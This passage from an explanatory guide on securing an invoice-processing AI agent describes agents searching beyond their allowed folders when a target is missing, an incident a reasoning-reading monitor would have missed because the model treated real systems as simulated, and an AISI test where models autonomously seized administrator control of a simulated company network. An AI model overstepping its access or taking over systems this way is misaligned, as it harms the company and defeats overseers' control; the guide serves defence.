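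Anthropic also recommends checking that the task is possible. Agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline, which could easily happen with invoices. If the shared folder is empty one morning, the agent might search other folders and open the customer file. The clerk's instructions should tell the agent to stop and report the problem.

A company that monitors its agents should watch what they do, not just how they explain it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Live monitors that block dangerous actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour. For the invoice agent, a simple alert when its machine contacts an unfamiliar server would be a good start.

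### An agent inside the company network

A permitted connection can be dangerous even when an agent has no open internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

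The models started on a virtual machine that was connected to the network but had no login for the company's Windows systems. They had to gain administrator control of the research department's computers, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
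|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

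The network was also small and had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today, so the test doesn't measure how the models would do against a company that keeps most of its work in Microsoft's cloud. AISI also hasn't measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

Even so, the models left their virtual machine through the network connection that the testers had given them, so they never had to escape from it. A Cloud PC with a route to the company's servers gives an agent a similar connection, along with a working company account, which the models lacked at the start of the test.

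The invoice agent is unlikely to begin such an attack by itself. The greater danger is a criminal who gets control of its machine and runs a different model from there, perhaps one without safeguards. The hypervisor would protect the clerk's laptop, but the criminal could still reach the company's servers. Resetting the machine after the job wouldn't remove the criminal from a server they had already entered.

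This is another reason to use a connector that leads only to the accounting server, since an intruder would have to break into that server before attacking anything else. A hosted browser limited to public websites gives an intruder no route into the internal network.

Active defenders should also help. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours even with nobody trying to stop it. If someone is watching, they can easily notice a machine used for invoices contacting dozens of unfamiliar servers. An agent that works overnight needs alerts that reach a person at night, or a rule that disconnects its machine automatically.
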